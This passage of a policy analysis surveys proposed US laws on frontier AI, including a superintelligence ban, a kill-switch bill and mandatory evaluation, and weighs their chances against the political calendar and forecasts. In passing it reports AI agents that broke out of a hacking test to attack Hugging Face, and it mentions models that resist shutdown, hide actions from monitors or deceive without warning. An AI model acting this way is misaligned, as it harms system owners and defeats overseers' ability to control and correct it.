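Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have introduced the bill closest to what ControlAI and MIRI want. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) would permanently ban superintelligence. According to Landes, it would also pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the only compute threshold it shares with ControlAI's training licence. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level department had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models.

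A president who dislikes an agency can usually weaken it by leaving its posts empty, but under this bill, empty posts would only prolong the pause. The president could still tell prosecutors not to enforce the bill, even though it carries penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Matching human abilities is a much lower standard than the plans generally use, and lawyers could argue that some existing models meet it. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's other criteria include the ability to speed up AI research and the ability to enter secured computer systems without permission, which OpenAI's agents did in July. A ban that might cover products already on sale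 will be harder to pass, and the definition would need revision before a court could apply it.

The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. This is the only part of these bills that approaches treaty leadership, but Congress can't force a president to negotiate.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a narrower House bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require companies to be able to cut off users and shut down their AI systems. It covers systems that took more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them and offers them to others. A company would have 15 days to report an incident such as a model resisting shutdown or hiding its actions from a monitor. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order a proportionate response, including a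 shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The company could appeal, but asking the Secretary to reconsider would not suspend the order.

The Secretary could use this power only late in a model's life, after an incident, and it might not apply to a developer that kept its best model entirely to itself. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. The July attack on Hugging Face began in a test of hacking ability, so OpenAI could have argued that it was excluded, although that argument would have been weaker once the agents left the test environment.

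The most direct proposal for mandatory evaluation is an older US Senate bill, S. 2938, which the Republican Josh Hawley introduced in 2025. It would require the Energy Department to run an evaluation programme for advanced AI. A developer that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. Congress Docket gives the bill's threshold as 10^26 FLOP.

| Bill | Licensing | Mandatory evaluation | Compute reporting | Treaty leadership |
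|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Temporary emergency orders | Annual audits and licensed verifiers | Registers developers, but not their training runs or clusters | None |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A pause, then federal model reviews, with superintelligence banned | Federal monitoring for dangerous abilities | No register in the sponsors' summary | A policy of seeking agreements |
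| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown orders after an incident | None | None | None |
| S. 2938 | No release without compliance | Energy Department programme | Some details of training | None |

Ro Khanna plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist and impose criminal penalties on employees who disable those safeguards. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws and has won a seat in the House, wants independently verified safety standards. None of the main proposals focuses on compute reporting, though it would be the easiest of the four acts to restore.

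### Counting the votes

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end a filibuster, so 56 Democrats would need four Republicans. They could plausibly find them for a moderate bill. Hawley has his own bill, and Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz have been revising an older one with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* cites a Politico report that drafts would make AI companies legally responsible for reducing their models' harms.

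A presidential veto is a much bigger obstacle. Congress can override one with two thirds of the votes in each chamber, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats, with 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, would need 31 Republican representatives (more than one in six) and 11 Republican senators (a quarter). They would need one more Republican for each Democrat who voted no, as some probably would on a bill with 20-year prison sentences. A treaty would also need 67 votes if every senator were present, and only a president could submit it.

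President Trump has given little reason to expect that he would sign a bill regulating frontier developers. In September he called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Before the election he said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress. He later said he might work with Democrats on health care, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026), but made no similar offer on AI.

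The president's position could still change. He reversed himself on testing within weeks in the spring of 2026, and the Super Intelligence Force might recommend rules when it reports in early 2027. The White House also wants Congress to override state AI laws, which gives Democrats something to trade. Trahan's new draft would override less state law than the original, so it would protect the public better, but he would probably be less willing to sign it.

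Congress might also attach AI rules to a bill the president needs. In late 2026 lawmakers from both parties were trying to add chip export controls to the annual defence bill. Congress overrode Trump's veto of an earlier defence bill in January 2021, the only override of his first term. Incident reporting or audits might become law this way in 2027. A pause on frontier training almost certainly wouldn't, because few members would risk the defence budget for it.

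So the new majority will probably get at most a modest law before January 2029, unless a crisis leads the president or dozens of Republicans to support a stronger one.

### Forecasts and the political calendar

Developers give some of the shortest forecasts. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI will fully automate AI research and development by 2028, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Companies have commercial reasons to sound confident, but they also see their models before anyone else.

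The evaluators at METR expect AI research to be automated later. Using a simple model based on current trends, they estimate that AI will be able to do over 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032. IFP adds that full automation might only sustain the current rate of progress, and that Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. A government that began regulating after AI research was automated might still be able to prevent superintelligence. But it would have less time to react if progress did speed up, and human researchers might understand less about the systems it was regulating.

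Forecasts of more general AI vary even more widely, partly because people define it differently. Anthropic expected powerful AI, its term for systems at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, as soon as late 2026 or 2027. Miotti estimated that superintelligence, a higher standard, would arrive three to 15 years from 2024, between 2027 and 2039.

A willing president would also need time to act. The table assumes that one takes office on 20 January 2029 and that Congress passes any necessary law by July. The reporting date assumes that officials move as quickly as Biden's, who issued their survey 88 days after he signed his order.

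| Federal act | Route | First effect |
|---|---|---|
| Compute reporting | An executive order, if the Defense Production Act or a similar law still allows it | April 2029 |
| Mandatory evaluation | A law with the FRONTIER Act's deadlines | Audits by July 2030, and licensed verifiers perhaps by early 2031 |
| Licensing | A new statute and agency | 2030, if Aguirre's estimate of about a year is right |
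| Treaty leadership | A treaty at the pace of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took about three years to negotiate and two more to enter into force | 2034 |

If the developers are right about 2028, even the fastest measure would begin after AI had taken over AI research. If METR's estimate is closer, there would be time for audits and licensing but not for a treaty negotiated at the usual speed. A government would have time to fail at all of this and try again only if the true date is near the end of Miotti's range. Most of the plans predicted dangerous systems within a few years, so by their forecasts a government that becomes willing in 2029 may well be too late. Plan A is the exception because it schedules its deal for about 2029, but that leaves very little time before superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030.

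### The case for waiting for a crisis

Some people who work on AI agreements expect a president to decide much faster than this table allows. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days, and President Kennedy worked through it with a small group of advisers, using the aerial photographs and ships they already had. If a president became equally frightened of superintelligence, officials would have to choose among the proposals and inspection methods that existed that week. They might first make a rough temporary deal with China, relying on satellites, spies, inspectors and sales records, and develop better methods while it held.

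On this view, a plan nobody will adopt today is still worth writing, because the alternative might be a bad law rather than no law. IFP worries that frightened politicians would pass something like a general ban on new data centres, which would slow AI research but also stop people from using AI to solve other problems.

Events in the summer of 2026 give this argument some support. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on about 21 July, and sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act two days later. They could do so because the drafting was largely finished. Obernolte and Trahan had published their first draft in June, and the text of the kill switch bill is dated 13 July.

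Neither bill became law, however. In September, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards, Saxena reported. Johnson had said a few days earlier that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, and the House soon left until after the election. Having a text ready saved weeks of drafting, but passing it still required a willing speaker and president. The attack did lead to the White House Accord, which is voluntary, so a crisis can also reduce the pressure for a law by prompting a weaker measure.

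### The case against

A plan that begins "when leaders understand the danger" gives no instructions for the time before they do. An engineer deciding whether to stay at a frontier developer, or a state senator with one bill to introduce this year, needs to know what helps in 2027. Such a plan is also hard to disprove, because its supporters can always say that the right crisis hasn't happened yet.

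The kind of crisis that would prompt federal regulation in time may never happen. It would have to be serious enough to change a president's mind, mild enough that people could recover from it, and early enough for the government to act. If a licensing agency takes a year to build, a warning six months before superintelligence is too late. A deceptive model might give no warning at all. In *AI 2027*'s race ending, the warning signs disappear as the danger grows.

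Drafts also become outdated. As algorithms improve and AI systems take over more of the research, a threshold or inspection method designed in 2026 may miss the dangerous models of 2029.

These objections are strong against a plan that only waits, but weaker against preparation, which costs little compared with the harm it might prevent. A plan that depends on future political will is reasonable if its early steps are useful even without that will, and if it identifies a warning sign that would appear early enough for the later steps to take effect before the danger arrives. MIRI's draft partly meets the first condition, since a chip register and trained inspectors would have other uses. It doesn't really meet the second, because MIRI leaves open what would change leaders' minds and when.

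IFP tries to meet both. It would have experts decide now which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power towards safety research or towards getting existing AI into wider use. This is easier to accept than a pause because it imposes almost no burden until the danger appears. But somebody has to detect that a company has crossed a threshold and persuade it to respond, and IFP relies on incentives that the government hasn't yet created.

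### Preparing without the president

IFP lists 23 preparatory measures, and most of them need federal action. Eight name Congress. Others fall to intelligence agencies, the Commerce Department or CAISI, whose budget IFP would raise to at least $84 million a year. At most five could start without the federal government. Companies could publish how much of their research AI is doing. Private donors could fund prizes for better ways to verify what a data centre is running, and companies could build test facilities and a data centre designed for full verification. Other countries' national AI institutes could develop shared guidelines and inspection methods.

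Committees in either chamber of Congress can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature. Democrats have signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues. A committee could also subpoena a list of each developer's largest training runs and computing clusters. This would recover some of the information the government used to get under Biden's order, though the list would soon be out of date and a company could fight the subpoena in court.

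The same committees could ask companies what they would do if a model resisted shutdown, and publish the answers. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen House members from both parties, plans to assess serious incidents as they happen and advise Congress on how to respond. The caucus has no power over developers, but it could shorten the time between an incident and a vote.

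Not all contact with China has to go through the White House either. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, plans a bill to let American AI companies, universities and think tanks work with Chinese counterparts on shared safety measures, tests and verification methods (Saxena). The bill would need the president's signature or a veto override, but researchers can already publish inspection methods for scientists in both countries to criticise. A president who wanted a deal would then have at least one method that both sides had examined.

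Lawyers can meanwhile draft an order restoring compute reporting, so that a willing president could sign it on the first day in office. They would have to update its thresholds regularly and find a legal basis that would still be valid in 2029. Congress could help by keeping the Defense Production Act's information-gathering power in force, which would not commit reluctant members to any particular AI policy.
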